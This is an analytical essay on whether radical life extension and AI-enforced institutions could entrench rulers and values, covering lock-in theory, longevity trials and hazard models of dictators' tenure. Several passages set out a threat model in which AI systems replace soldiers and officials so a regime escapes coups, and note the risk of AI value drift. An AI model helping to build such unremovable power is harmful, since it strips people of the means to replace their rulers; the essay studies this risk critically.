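# Would longer lives and AI-enforced institutions freeze power and values in place?

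## The claim to be judged and the terms it needs

Turnover is the replacement of the people or values that direct an institution or society. Votes, coups and resignations cause some of it. Death causes more, because kings, judges, professors and company founders all eventually die and someone else takes over. Since at least the early 1970s, philosophers and political theorists have asked what a society would lose if medicine delayed those deaths by decades or centuries. In the last few years, the worry has expanded to include artificial intelligence.

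The claim is that life extension, meaning medical treatment that slows, stops or reverses ageing, would remove one cause of turnover in power and values, and that institutions whose rules AI systems interpret and carry out would remove most of the others. On this view, whoever held power when both arrived, or whatever values prevailed then, could stay in place for a very long time.

Both halves of the claim appear in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill. It argues that people who wanted to control the future have always faced the same obstacles: they die, they cannot determine what the next generation will value, and they cannot build an institution that will reliably pursue their goals without them. MacAskill thinks new technology could remove these obstacles within the lifetimes of people now living. It would also give rulers who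 expect to live for centuries a selfish reason to secure the distant future, whereas earlier rulers needed an ideology to care about it.

Neither longer lives nor AI-enforced institutions would do much alone to freeze power and values in place. A ruler who never ages can still lose a war or be overthrown by his own generals. Even if AI enforcement made coups impossible, the government would still need a new leader when the old one died, and the new one might want something different. The claim is mostly about the two combined, and since nobody has yet lived under both, the evidence has to come from cases that bear on only part of it.

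### What the terms mean

Hazard is the chance per year that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. A fifteen-year-old car is more likely to be scrapped this year than a two-year-old one, so a car's hazard rises with age. So does a person's, after early adulthood. Stopping ageing would end that rise, but the hazard would stay above zero. A commenter called smallsilo estimated the effect under *Against immortality?* (2022), a forum post by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Americans between 15 and 34 die at a rate of about 0.1% a year. If that rate held for life, the chance of surviving *t* years would be e^(−0.001*t*), which falls to one half when *t* = ln 2 / 0.001, or roughly 700 years. Smallsilo suspects the real time would be longer, because safer cars and better medicine should reduce other causes of death too. Even in this extreme case people would still die, so "radical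 life extension", which means adding many decades or more, is a better term than "immortality".

Entrenchment means that a power holder or a rule becomes harder to remove over time. For example, a tennis-club chairman entrenches himself by putting another friend each year on the committee that picks the chairman. His hazard of removal, which is his chance of losing the post in a given year, falls the longer he stays.

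Lock-in is the point after which the range of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of society has become much narrower. A town can choose among many street layouts before it builds, but very few remain practical once houses line the streets, and the streets often outlast the houses. The definition follows Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the paper on which MacAskill builds, and it departs from ordinary usage in two ways. First, a locked-in society can still change, so a country that could only ever swing between boom and bust would count. Second, a society can be locked in even if someone could change its course. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in by the near impossibility of change. MacAskill objects that this leaves out rulers who could alter their society tomorrow but never will, which is the case most people have in mind. The broader definition is somewhat vague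 because, as MacAskill concedes, no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker kinds of lasting influence. Any claim that power would "freeze" is therefore a claim about degree.

Entrenchment can grow into lock-in, and MacAskill calls the threshold "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for forty. This is a demanding premise, because each period in power has to secure a longer one. Many rulers have managed the first step and then fallen.

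A regime is the group in power together with its rules for governing. If a football club changes its manager every season but the same owners keep hiring and firing in the same way, the regime is the owners and their way of running the club. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The definition requires only human-level ability because Forethought holds that the argument for lock-in doesn't depend on anything greater.

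An AI-enforced institution is an organisation or legal order in which AI systems, rather than human officials, interpret and carry out the rules. A car park barrier already enforces one rule without an attendant. Enforcing a constitution would also require systems that can judge what a rule means in cases its drafters never imagined. Such systems might undergo value drift, which is unplanned change over time in the goals that a person, an AI system or an institution pursues. Much of the dispute about these systems is over whether their builders could prevent that drift.

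### Three things that could freeze

The claim that "power and values" would freeze combines claims about the people who hold power, the regime that rules and the values that prevail. In practice, one of these can change while the others stay the same.

Nursultan Nazarbayev led the Communist Party of Soviet Kazakhstan from 1989. The regime in which he had risen was gone by the end of 1991, along with its official creed, but he stayed on as president of independent Kazakhstan until 2019.

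Mexico had the reverse arrangement. For most of the twentieth century each president served a single six-year term and left on time, but the same party governed from 1929 to 2000. Term limits replaced the president and left the regime in place, so they may not be enough to keep a society open. A regime can also survive a change in its own values. The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China outlived Stalin and Mao, but their ideology changed. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's judgement that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries.

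Values can outlast both a ruler and a regime. Presenting his book *Our Posthuman Future*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) observed that the only Russians still voting Communist were those over sixty-five, who had formed their outlook under a state that no longer existed. He expected the party to disappear once they died. But in the official count of the 2021 parliamentary election, it took about 19% of the vote, when anyone who had been over sixty-five in 2002 was at least eighty-four. Younger Russians may have taken up the old values, or a Communist vote may have become a protest vote.

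Longer lives most directly affect who holds power, while AI enforcement most directly affects the regime and its rules. Both can affect values. MacAskill's essay for Forethought treats values as much more important than the survival of any individual or regime. It adds that values could persist even without longer lives, because people who can design their successors, whether AI systems or children, can choose what those successors will want.

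### What has caused turnover so far

Forethought lists four reasons why governments have failed to last: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology or social organisation, and internal rebellion. When the subject also includes courts, universities and public opinion, the list should include elections and people changing their minds.

| Cause of turnover | What it mostly replaces | What would stop it |
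|---|---|---|
| Death and decline with age | Holders; values, more slowly | Radical life extension, or AI systems as the holders |
| Coups and revolts | Holders and regimes | AI systems that do the work of soldiers, police and officials |
| Elections and term rules | Holders, sometimes regimes | Incumbents who cancel or evade the rules |
| Foreign defeat | Regimes | A single dominant power, or defence much easier than attack |
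| New technology | Regimes and values | An end to major inventions, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Changed minds | Values | People who fix their own beliefs, or who design the beliefs of others |

Death changes values through cohort replacement, the shift in a population's average opinion as older birth groups die and younger ones come of age. Familiar examples of the other entries include Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended in military defeat after twelve years, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread.

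The right-hand column is a problem for the simple form of the claim. AI enforcement directly reduces the threat of coups and revolts, because a ruler who no longer depends on human soldiers need not fear that they will change sides. It does much less to prevent foreign defeat or disruption by new technology, unless one power already dominates the world or attack has become hopeless, and both are large further assumptions. It could either block or protect changes of power through elections, because a machine that enforces a constitution to the letter would enforce a two-term limit as strictly as a presidency for life.

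### Who raised the worry, and who resists it

The philosopher Hans Jonas raised the problem early, in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), when advances in cell biology had begun to make the length of life look like something people might choose. He reasoned that if a whole population lived longer, new people would arrive more slowly. If nobody died, nobody could be born either, and the world would fill with known individuals and no surprises. Jonas used Hannah Arendt's word "natality" for what would be lost, the constant supply of people who see the world for the first time, and thought that no amount of accumulated experience could replace it. He said he was not making a prediction, and he admitted to a bias. His concern was the freshness of a society, and he did not discuss tyrants.

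Fukuyama added a political argument. Status and income rise with age in company hierarchies, universities and boards of trustees, and he doubted that any of these could work if people had to compete with their great-great-grandchildren for the same job. He also held that people form a world view by twenty-five or thirty and then keep it, so political change has to wait for a generation to pass. The US President's Council on Bioethics, on which he served, raised similar concerns about blocked succession in its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy*. Fukuyama has kept to this argument since. He told Joseph Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that Castro and Franco had lived well past what should have been the end of their political lives. In *Against Life Extension*, a column for the magazine Persuasion, he expected slower social change to collide with ever faster technological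 change.

The best early reply came in a public debate moderated by Morton Kondracke, *What are the Possibilities and the Pitfalls in Aging Research* (Fukuyama, Bailey and Kondracke, 2003). Fukuyama called life extension a negative externality, good for each person who gets it but harmful to everyone else, though he did not want to block the research. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, answered that newcomers don't have to wait for incumbents to die. Bill Gates, for example, founded his own company instead of working his way up IBM, and elections let newcomers replace incumbents in politics. Caplan repeats the point about firms in *Fukuyama's Perfectly Horrifying Example*, published on Bet On It.

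This argument seems right about software companies but is much less convincing about posts that have no competitor, since nobody can found a rival supreme court or a rival North Korean government. It also relies on causes of turnover that AI enforcement might remove.

Cotton-Barratt hesitantly made the general case against radical life extension. He would gladly lengthen lives by 10% or 50%, but he would not press a hypothetical button that would have made people immortal a thousand years ago, mainly because he feared that some dictator would have conquered the world and kept it. He guessed that an ideal society would have immortality but, very tentatively, that it would make ours worse. One commenter countered with researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that dictators who did not age would last only about four years longer on average. Cotton-Barratt found this only somewhat reassuring, because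 he was worried about the rare ruler who could hold on for a thousand years, and it is hard to judge that risk from an average.

Other commenters disagreed more strongly. Matt Brooks pointed out that brilliant and decent people would live longer too, that they far outnumber would-be dictators, and that delaying life extension means more deaths. Heye Groß blamed old people's closed-mindedness on inflammation in ageing brains, which a treatment for ageing ought to cure. Stefan Schubert doubted explanations of this sort, because people become slow to change their moral and political views long before their minds decline. This disagreement matters because life extension would treat rigidity caused by ageing but worsen rigidity that comes from having held a view for decades.

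The worry is also increasingly about present politics. Harvard Gazette's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026) identifies the real change as the growing number of people who reach 80 or 90 while births fall, which requires no breakthrough.

### The order of the assessment

Biology comes first because the claim depends on rulers and professors living much longer. If the prospective treatments add only a few healthy years, the first half of the claim fails and only the part about AI remains. Many added decades would keep the first half plausible, especially if people in power got the treatments first.

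The effect of longer lives on rulers depends partly on how they leave office now. If rivals or voters remove most of them well before old age, ending ageing would change little, and Sandberg's estimate suggests this is the case. It would matter more if a sizeable group left office only because of age. The effect also depends on what follows a ruler's death. If a like-minded successor carries on as before, the death did little for turnover.

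In science, the claim gains support if outsiders enter a field and do good work there after its leading figure dies. Shifts in public opinion support it to the extent that they come from younger cohorts replacing older ones rather than from people changing their minds. The claim is also stronger the more posts and fortunes pass on only at death, such as life judgeships and founders' controlling shares, and the more power they carry.

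The AI half of the claim depends on whether machine enforcement would shut off the other causes of turnover. It is weaker if AI systems drift from their goals or people can still subvert them. The two halves must then be calculated together, because the claim holds only if the combination lengthens terms in power far more than either half does alone. If AI enforcement accounts for nearly all of the increase, life extension is a side issue, and rules aimed at long-lived people would miss the danger.

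The last topic is remedies that force turnover without waiting for people to die. They include term limits, retirement ages and sunset clauses, which make a law, power or arrangement expire on a set date unless someone renews it. If these rules have usually survived incumbents who wanted to remove them, preventing a freeze is a problem of institutional design. If incumbents usually find a way round them, nothing yet replaces death as a reliable source of turnover.

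## Checking how far lives could lengthen, and for whom

Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people. Several treatments lengthen the lives of mice, and in 2026 doctors began human trials of a method that makes old cells behave more like young ones. Most people who think lives will soon be much longer expect AI to turn this early work into a treatment for the whole body.

### Results in people, mice and cells

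The method is partial cellular reprogramming. Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. A fully reprogrammed nerve cell no longer works as a nerve cell and may become cancerous. Partial reprogramming switches on some of the genes for a limited time, so that the cell regains features of youth but continues to function as the same type of cell. According to Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, researchers in David Sinclair's Harvard laboratory and their colleagues found in 2020 that three of the four genes reversed vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

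Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, is now testing those three genes in people under the name ER-100. An injected virus carries the genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye. They switch on when the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, and off when the patient stops. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes the first patient, a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma who had the injection in California in April 2026.

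Results for three patients came out in October. On its *Pipeline* page, Life Biosciences reports no serious adverse events after 56 days. Two of the three patients improved on a standard visual field test, gaining more than 4 decibels at 28% or more of the points tested. The trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose.

This is encouraging evidence of safety but weak evidence of benefit. The trial has no untreated group for comparison, and people often score better on visual field tests with practice. The patients took doxycycline for exactly those 56 days, so the results don't show whether any improvement lasts once the genes are off.

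Even a clear success would be evidence about only one nerve. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist in Melbourne, told Ledford that whether the treated cells are truly younger is a bigger question. The company's chief scientific officer, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, said it was not attempting whole-body rejuvenation for now. The eye is a relatively safe place to start because side effects are less likely to be fatal. A whole-body treatment would also have to work in organs such as the liver, whose cells, unlike nerve cells, can still divide. The company has only animal results for such organs.

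In *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes in Aged Mice*, Macip and colleagues (2024) tested the same three genes in whole animals, giving them to mice 124 weeks old. Median remaining life rose from about 9 weeks to 18.5, which more than doubled the time the mice had left but lengthened their whole lives by only about 7%.

Drugs against ageing have been tested for longer, and they too have shown more in mice than in people. Harrison and colleagues (2009) fed rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take, to mice already 600 days old. The age by which 90% had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In the PEARL trial (2025), people took low weekly doses for 48 weeks. The main outcome, fat around the organs, did not change significantly, although women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. The best-known planned trial of metformin,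 a cheap diabetes drug, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for around six years to see whether the drug delays several diseases of age at once. Its organisers were still short of money in 2025, about a decade after they proposed it.

Trials like these are slow. Waiting to see whether a drug makes fifty-year-olds live longer would take decades, so researchers want a biomarker, a measurement that shows within months whether ageing has slowed. The leading candidates estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. But a drug might change these marks without lengthening life, and no measure yet reliably predicts how a treatment will affect lifespan. *From snake oil to biohacking* (Bozrova, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the US agency ARPA-H put $144 million into such biomarkers and into testing drugs.

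AI has helped most at the earliest stage, the design of molecules. In *Accelerating Life Sciences Research* (2025), OpenAI reported work with Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. A specialised language model redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised the markers of reprogramming more than fiftyfold compared with the natural proteins. These markers show that cells are moving towards the stem-cell state. A patient needs cells that stop partway, so more efficient reprogramming is useful only if doctors can control it.

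AI-designed drugs have also reached patients, though to treat a disease and not ageing itself. Generative AI helped Insilico Medicine find the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a scarring lung disease that mostly affects older people. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while the placebo group lost about 20.

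### The forecast of 150 years and the case against it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he guesses that this could double the human lifespan to about 150. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so a second doubling would be "on trend". He also notes that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. Once lifespans reach 150, he suggests, people might survive long enough to receive each next improvement, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows this. MacAskill applies the same idea, known as escape velocity, to regimes. Amodei repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2025. In *The Adolescence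 of Technology* (2026) he was more guarded, and called a great increase in lifespan possible if AI delivers a century of medical progress in a few years.

The argument from the trend in life expectancy is the weakest part. If half of all children died at birth and everyone else died at 70, life expectancy would be 35. Saving every child would double it to 70 without slowing anyone's ageing. Something close to this happened in the last two centuries. *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit*, on the blog Economics from the Top Down, reports that for most of history about half of all children died before 15, whereas now the vast majority grow up. By contrast, a hundred-year-old could expect to live another 1.1 years in 1950 and only about 1.5 in 2023. Amodei acknowledges that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, but he still treats their size as a precedent.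 Rich countries can't repeat those gains because they already prevent nearly all childhood deaths.

S. Jay Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued since 1990 that radical life extension is implausible. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), he and his colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed in nearly all of these places, and concluded that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men this century. They argue that once most deaths occur in old age, curing one disease mainly leaves people to die of another a little later.

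But demographers have often set the ceiling on life expectancy too low. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, showed that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840, passing one supposed maximum after another. Biologists also disagree with one another. Steven Austad, who studies ageing in animals, has a long-running bet with Olshansky that someone alive in 2000 will reach 150.

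Olshansky also allows an exception to his conclusion if medicine can markedly slow ageing itself. He and Amodei therefore agree that past trends don't point to lives of 150 years, and that a treatment that slowed ageing would break with those trends. They disagree about whether such a treatment is coming, and demographic data can't settle that.

The length of human trials is the harder obstacle for Amodei's timetable. In the ER-100 trial, the first patient at each new dose waits 28 days for a safety review before the trial can proceed, according to its registration on Veeva. The first phase, in about a dozen people with glaucoma, may last up to five years. AI can find candidate treatments much faster than this, but researchers must still wait to see how patients fare. Amodei recognises this and thinks a reliable biomarker may be the most important missing piece, because it would let researchers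 improve treatments without waiting for people to die. Treatments that add a few healthy years seem quite plausible within ten or twenty years. A lifespan of 150 by the late 2030s would require a reliable biomarker very soon, followed by a treatment that is safe throughout the body.

### The arithmetic of slowing, stopping and reversing

Smallsilo's estimate of roughly 700 years (more exactly, 693) is the time by which half the people would be dead if the risk of death stayed at 0.1% a year. Mean remaining life would be longer, at 1,000 years (1 divided by the yearly risk), because a few people would live extremely long. One in ten would pass 2,300 years. Doubling the assumed risk to 0.2% a year would halve all these figures.

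Anything short of stopping aging completely would lengthen lives far less. In rich countries, an adult's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. In a simple model, that risk rises from 0.1% at age 30 to 3.2% at 70. The table gives the age by which half of those treated would have died.

| What the treatment does | Treated at 30 | Treated at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77 | 82 |
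| Halves the risk of death at every later age | 85 | 88 |
| Slows ageing to half speed | 109 | 85 |
| Stops ageing | 723 | 92 |
| Returns the risk to its level at 30 and holds it there | 723 | 763 |

Halving everyone's risk of death would be an enormous medical achievement, but it would add only about eight years to life expectancy at 30, because the risk doubles with every eight years of age. This is why Olshansky expects so little from curing diseases one at a time.

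The right-hand column matters more for people already in power. People whose ageing stopped at 70 would keep a seventy-year-old's risk of death, so half would die within 22 years. Today's older rulers could expect to live for centuries only if a treatment reversed most of their ageing so far. Partial reprogramming is the main candidate for such a treatment.

Even 20 or 30 more healthy years would raise several of the worries in this debate. Judges and professors with lifetime posts could stay decades longer, fortunes would have more time to compound under one owner, and public opinion would change more slowly if that change depends on older generations dying. One person could rule for centuries only if ageing stopped or reversed. AI systems could preserve a regime's values after its founders die even if people lived no longer than they do now.

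### Who would be treated first

Price depends on which kind of treatment works. Metformin and rapamycin are old drugs that other companies can copy, and metformin costs very little. Gene therapy can cost far more. Luxturna, approved for a rare inherited blindness, uses the same type of virus as ER-100 and went on sale in 2018 at $850,000 for both eyes. If rejuvenation took a series of such injections across many organs, only the very rich and the heads of wealthy states could get it at first. Economics from the Top Down warns that the rich would hoard such a treatment, whereas the past rise in life expectancy made lifespans more equal.

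Early access to anti-ageing treatments has often done people no good. Bozrova writes that the most advanced treatments now reach only the very wealthy and almost always turn out to be quackery. She also mentions six Chinese rulers who died from an "elixir of immortality", and the Russian physician Alexander Bogdanov, who died in 1928 after a blood exchange meant to rejuvenate him. A ruler who takes an unproven treatment ten years before everyone else is exposed to risks that trials are meant to detect.

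Rulers are interested in longer lives all the same. On 3 September 2025, before a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both then 72, discussing the subject. Meduza's *From hot mics to hard math* (2025) reports that Xi said that at 70 "you are still a child". Putin answered through an interpreter that doctors could transplant organs continuously and that people might "even achieve immortality", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (2025). The Insider's *Xi and I are gonna live forever* reports that Xi mentioned forecasts of people living to 150 this century. Transplants are a poor way to reach that age, because each one is major surgery, the drugs that prevent rejection weaken the immune system, and nobody can replace an ageing brain.

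Putin returned to the subject that November at an AI conference. He said lives might reach 150 years but that this would "always be insufficient. Just like money", according to Charter 97's *Putin Again Talked About Living To 150 Years Of Age* (2025). His goal for the country was much lower, an average of 80 years for women and slightly less for men, which much of western Europe has already passed.

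Vladimir Putin's government is spending heavily on anti-ageing research, which a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hebrew as Globes' *How Putin Turned the Pursuit of Longevity into a $26 Billion Project* (2026) describes as a Kremlin priority. The state programme, New Health Preservation Technologies, began in 2024 and covers gene therapy against cell ageing, printed tissues, and organs grown in miniature pigs, according to a summary on Inbox.lv. Mikhail Kovalchuk, a close friend of Putin's who heads the Kurchatov Institute, may have been one of the main forces behind it. A source close to the Kremlin attributed the project to "an obsession amplified by lobbying", according to Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026).

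In November 2026 Kovalchuk said that his institute keeps more than 7,000 monkeys and is studying the oldest of them. The institute has also set up a bank of blood from long-lived primates with a surgery centre. The same month, *Putin's Daughter Wants to "Cheat God"* (Navot, 2026) described a plan by Maria Vorontsova, Putin's elder daughter and an endocrinologist, for people to reach 85 or 90 first and break through biological limits later.

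The $26 billion shows how much the Kremlin wants longer lives, but it isn't evidence that they are close. Officials say the programme should save 175,000 lives by 2030, equal to about five weeks of deaths in Russia, where about 1.8 million people die each year. Better treatment of heart disease could achieve that without slowing ageing. Private spending is no better a guide to progress. Google's founders set up Calico to study ageing in 2013, and Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion, but neither has brought a treatment for ageing to market.

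If a state programme did succeed, the ruler who paid for it would not have to wait for regulators or worry about the price. He could also decide who else received the treatment, and offer it to generals and officials in return for loyalty.

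## Estimating how much longer rulers would stay without ageing

Anders Sandberg estimates that dictators who did not age would stay in power only about four years longer. This is plausible as an average, but it is little help in judging the few rulers who people fear might stay for centuries.

### From past terms to a forecast

Counting the rulers who die in office can either overstate or understate how often ageing ends their rule. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* (2019) lists how autocrats lost power, and two of its Algerian cases show these errors. Houari Boumediene died in office in 1978 of a rare blood disease, long before old age, so the count would include him even though ageing had little to do with his death. It would leave out Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who resigned in 2019, aged 82, under pressure from protesters and the army. But he had rarely appeared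 in public since a stroke in 2013, and a healthier man might have held on.

Researchers therefore start by calculating the hazard for each year in office. If 100 rulers reach their tenth anniversary and eight are gone before the eleventh, the hazard for that year is 8%. A ruler still in power when the records end counts only for the years he has served, since nobody knows how long he will last.

The Cox proportional hazards model separates the effect of age from the effect of time in office. When a ruler falls in, say, his ninth year, the researcher compares him with everyone else who reached a ninth year. If those who fall tend to be older than those who stay, age raises the hazard, or risk of falling. The hazard is h₀(t) × e^(βa), where h₀(t) depends only on time in office, *a* is the ruler's age, and e^β is the factor by which each extra year of age multiplies the risk.

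To remove the effect of ageing, the researcher fixes *a* at the ruler's age on taking office but lets the years in office keep rising. The resulting lower hazards give a new forecast of the share of rulers who would remain after one year, two years and so on. Adding up those shares gives the new average term.

The estimate works only if the effects of age and time in office can be separated. Rulers age while in power, but some take over at 30 and others at 70. Magni Berton and Panel (2014), in *Elderhood and compliance*, found a correlation of only 0.3 between age and time in office across 149 countries, which is low enough to separate the two.

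A more serious problem is that the Cox model assumes each characteristic multiplies the hazard by the same factor early and late in a term. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, rejected the model for their main analysis because the hazard follows a different course in democracies and autocracies. The risk of removal stays roughly constant in a democracy, but in the most autocratic systems it starts higher and falls, so that after sixteen years a ruler faces about a quarter of the risk he faced after one. The problem matters less for an estimate that covers only autocrats, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith got similar results on leaders' health when they tried a Cox model.

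### Sandberg's four years

Sandberg estimated that without ageing, rulers would stay in power four years longer than the existing average of "something like 12 years or more". He fitted a Cox model to a database of political leaders, using an index of how authoritarian each government was, and gave the result in a podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*.

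Sandberg's explanation was that few dictators last long enough for age to matter. A new dictator has many enemies and may fall quickly. His risk of losing power drops as he gets rid of competitors, stays fairly low for a time and then rises slowly, partly because he is ageing. Sandberg said that most dictators lose power to the dangerous people they surround themselves with, and that relatively few die at home in bed.

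Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's results support part of this account. In the most autocratic systems, the risk of losing office under the regime's own rules, as when a ruling party replaces its leader, falls steeply the longer a leader stays in power. The risk of a coup or revolution generally changes little.

Sandberg doesn't appear to have published the analysis, so nobody else can check which rulers he included or how wide the margin of error was. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, told another guest that Sandberg had "written a paper" on the question, but Sandberg called his work "a little statistical model". People have repeated the number with more confidence than this warrants. When Howard (2024) raised the subject of ageless rulers in *Forever Leaders* on the forum LessWrong, the first commenter cited the four years as "data" and linked to the comments on Cotton-Barratt's post, where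 someone had quoted the podcast.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce if the hazards are constant, because the average term is then 1 divided by the yearly hazard. An average of 12 years means a total hazard of 1/12 a year. Sandberg's result implies that 1/16 of this comes from causes other than ageing and 1/48 from ageing:

1/16 + 1/48 = 3/48 + 1/48 = 4/48 = 1/12

Take away the 1/48 and the average term becomes 16 years.

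A second calculation gives the same four years. Ageing accounts for a quarter of the total hazard, so a quarter of rulers leave because of it. Without ageing, those rulers would stay another 16 years on average, which adds 4 years to the average across all rulers. The estimate thus depends on how many rulers ageing removes and how long they would otherwise have stayed.

Other data suggest an even smaller gain. Among the 310 leaders whom Bueno de Mesquita and Smith place in their most autocratic group, the average term was 5.2 years, and half had left within 2.4 years. About 13% died in office. If those deaths were the only effect of ageing, removing them would lengthen the average to 5.2 / 0.87, or 6 years, a gain of about nine months. This estimate is probably too low, because age also makes rulers easier to overthrow. Sandberg's average of 12 years may be higher because he looked at a narrower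 group of dictators or averaged their terms differently, but it is impossible to tell without a paper.

### Would Stalin still be in power?

Bryan Caplan thinks the average is irrelevant to the worst regimes. On the same podcast, from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he noted that Stalin had sponsored research into life extension, and he gave an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling the Soviet Union. He argued that Stalin had worked out how to gain and keep absolute power, and that no foreign state could have removed him once he had nuclear weapons. When Wiblin mentioned Sandberg's result, Caplan replied that he didn't see such collapses among truly totalitarian rulers, whose governments controlled every important part of life. Of the rulers he had listed, only Pol Pot lost power in his own lifetime, after a Vietnamese invasion that Cambodia had no nuclear weapons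 to deter.

The two views are far apart. Stalin died in 1953, 65 years before the interview. At Sandberg's hazard of 1/16 a year, an ageless ruler would have about a 2% chance (e^(−65/16)) of lasting that long. For an 80% chance, the hazard would have to be about 1 in 290 a year. Accidents and illness would account for a good part of even that hazard. At the death rate of young American adults, about 0.1% a year, they alone would kill 6% of rulers over 65 years.

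Caplan is right that Stalin was not an average autocrat, but his argument rests on very few cases. Foreign armies ended two of his four examples, including Nazi Germany, where Hitler killed himself as Soviet troops closed in. Caplan's evidence is stronger on overthrow from within. Stalin, Mao, Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il had roughly 115 years of firm control among them, and none fell to rivals. But even if such rulers faced a 1 in 50 risk of overthrow each year, there would be a 10% chance of seeing no overthrow in 115 years, and an ageless Stalin would have had only a 27% chance of still being in power in 2018.

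The choice of cases is also somewhat circular, since a ruler may count as having complete control partly because nobody managed to remove him. Soviet leaders removed Khrushchev in 1964, but Caplan excludes this case because Khrushchev had relaxed totalitarian control. Caplan's 80% is best taken as an informed guess by someone who knows Soviet history well.

### Rare rulers whom nobody can remove

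The worry that Cotton-Barratt raised about thousand-year rulers needs a weaker claim than Caplan's. He supposed that they might be 2% of dictators, and doubted that the data were rich enough to reveal them. Suppose, then, that 2% of rulers faced a hazard of only 1 in 1,000 once ageing ended, while the other 98% faced 1 in 16. The average term would be:

0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 16 = 20 + 15.7 ≈ 36 years

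Two rulers in every hundred would be enough to more than double Sandberg's figure. But 36 years is still a poor guide to how long rulers would stay, because almost none would stay for close to that long. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 ageless rulers over time.

| Years after taking power | Ordinary rulers still in office (of 980) | Very secure rulers still in office (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
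| 10 | 525 | 20 |
| 30 | 150 | 19 |
| 100 | 2 | 18 |
| 500 | 0 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 7 |

The two groups become easy to tell apart only after a century or so, and no ruler has ever stayed that long, because ageing intervenes. If ageing added its 1/48 a year to everyone's hazard, as in the simple sum, the secure rulers would average 46 years in power. The average for all rulers would be 12.7 years instead of 12, and that difference of about eight months could easily be chance. The secure rulers would not stand out individually either. About 90 of the 1,000 rulers would last 30 years, and 80 of those would be ordinary rulers who had been lucky.

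If rulers are a mixture of secure and insecure, the insecure ones leave first, so the average risk of losing office among those who remain should fall with time. But with only 2% in the secure group, the risk from causes other than ageing would have fallen by just a tenth after 30 years. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that the risk of a coup stays roughly constant in autocracies, which is evidence against a large group of untouchable rulers, but not against a very small one.

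Statisticians can study populations like this with *split-population* models, which allow for the possibility that some members were never at risk. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) used one to forecast coups and revolts, estimating which leaders were at risk and how soon those leaders would be removed. Such a model could show that some rulers had been safe for decades, but not whether their yearly risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, because hardly any would have fallen in either case. The study's reasoning is also consistent with long rule becoming more dangerous, since a leader who consolidates power may create more discontent among the people he excludes.

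Rulers who die in office are also likely to be more secure in power than the average ruler. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a dictator who keeps power until he dies of natural causes has generally kept his followers' loyalty. Sandberg's calculation assumes that without ageing these rulers would stay for another 16 years, like other rulers. If they could expect another 100, ending ageing would add a quarter of that to the average term, or 25 years instead of 4.

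These figures don't show that a thousand-year ruler is likely. Cotton-Barratt assumed the 2%, and the average depends heavily on it. If only one ruler in a thousand were that secure, the average term would be 17 years. The assumed yearly hazard of 1 in 1,000 is also extremely low. It equals a young adult's risk of dying from all causes, so it leaves no room for coups, revolts or wars. Keeping the 2% but adding a 1-in-200 yearly risk of overthrow would cut the secure rulers' average from 1,000 years to 167 and the average for all rulers from 36 to 19. The records don't show whether any ruler has ever faced a hazard as low as 1 in 1,000, though AI systems that did the work of soldiers might make such safety easier to achieve.

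### How supporters and rebels would respond

The estimates so far leave out how people around a ruler might change their behaviour if the ruler didn't age. People plan around a ruler's death. A general may abandon a dying president who will soon be unable to pay him, while a rebel may put off a dangerous uprising because the president will soon be gone.

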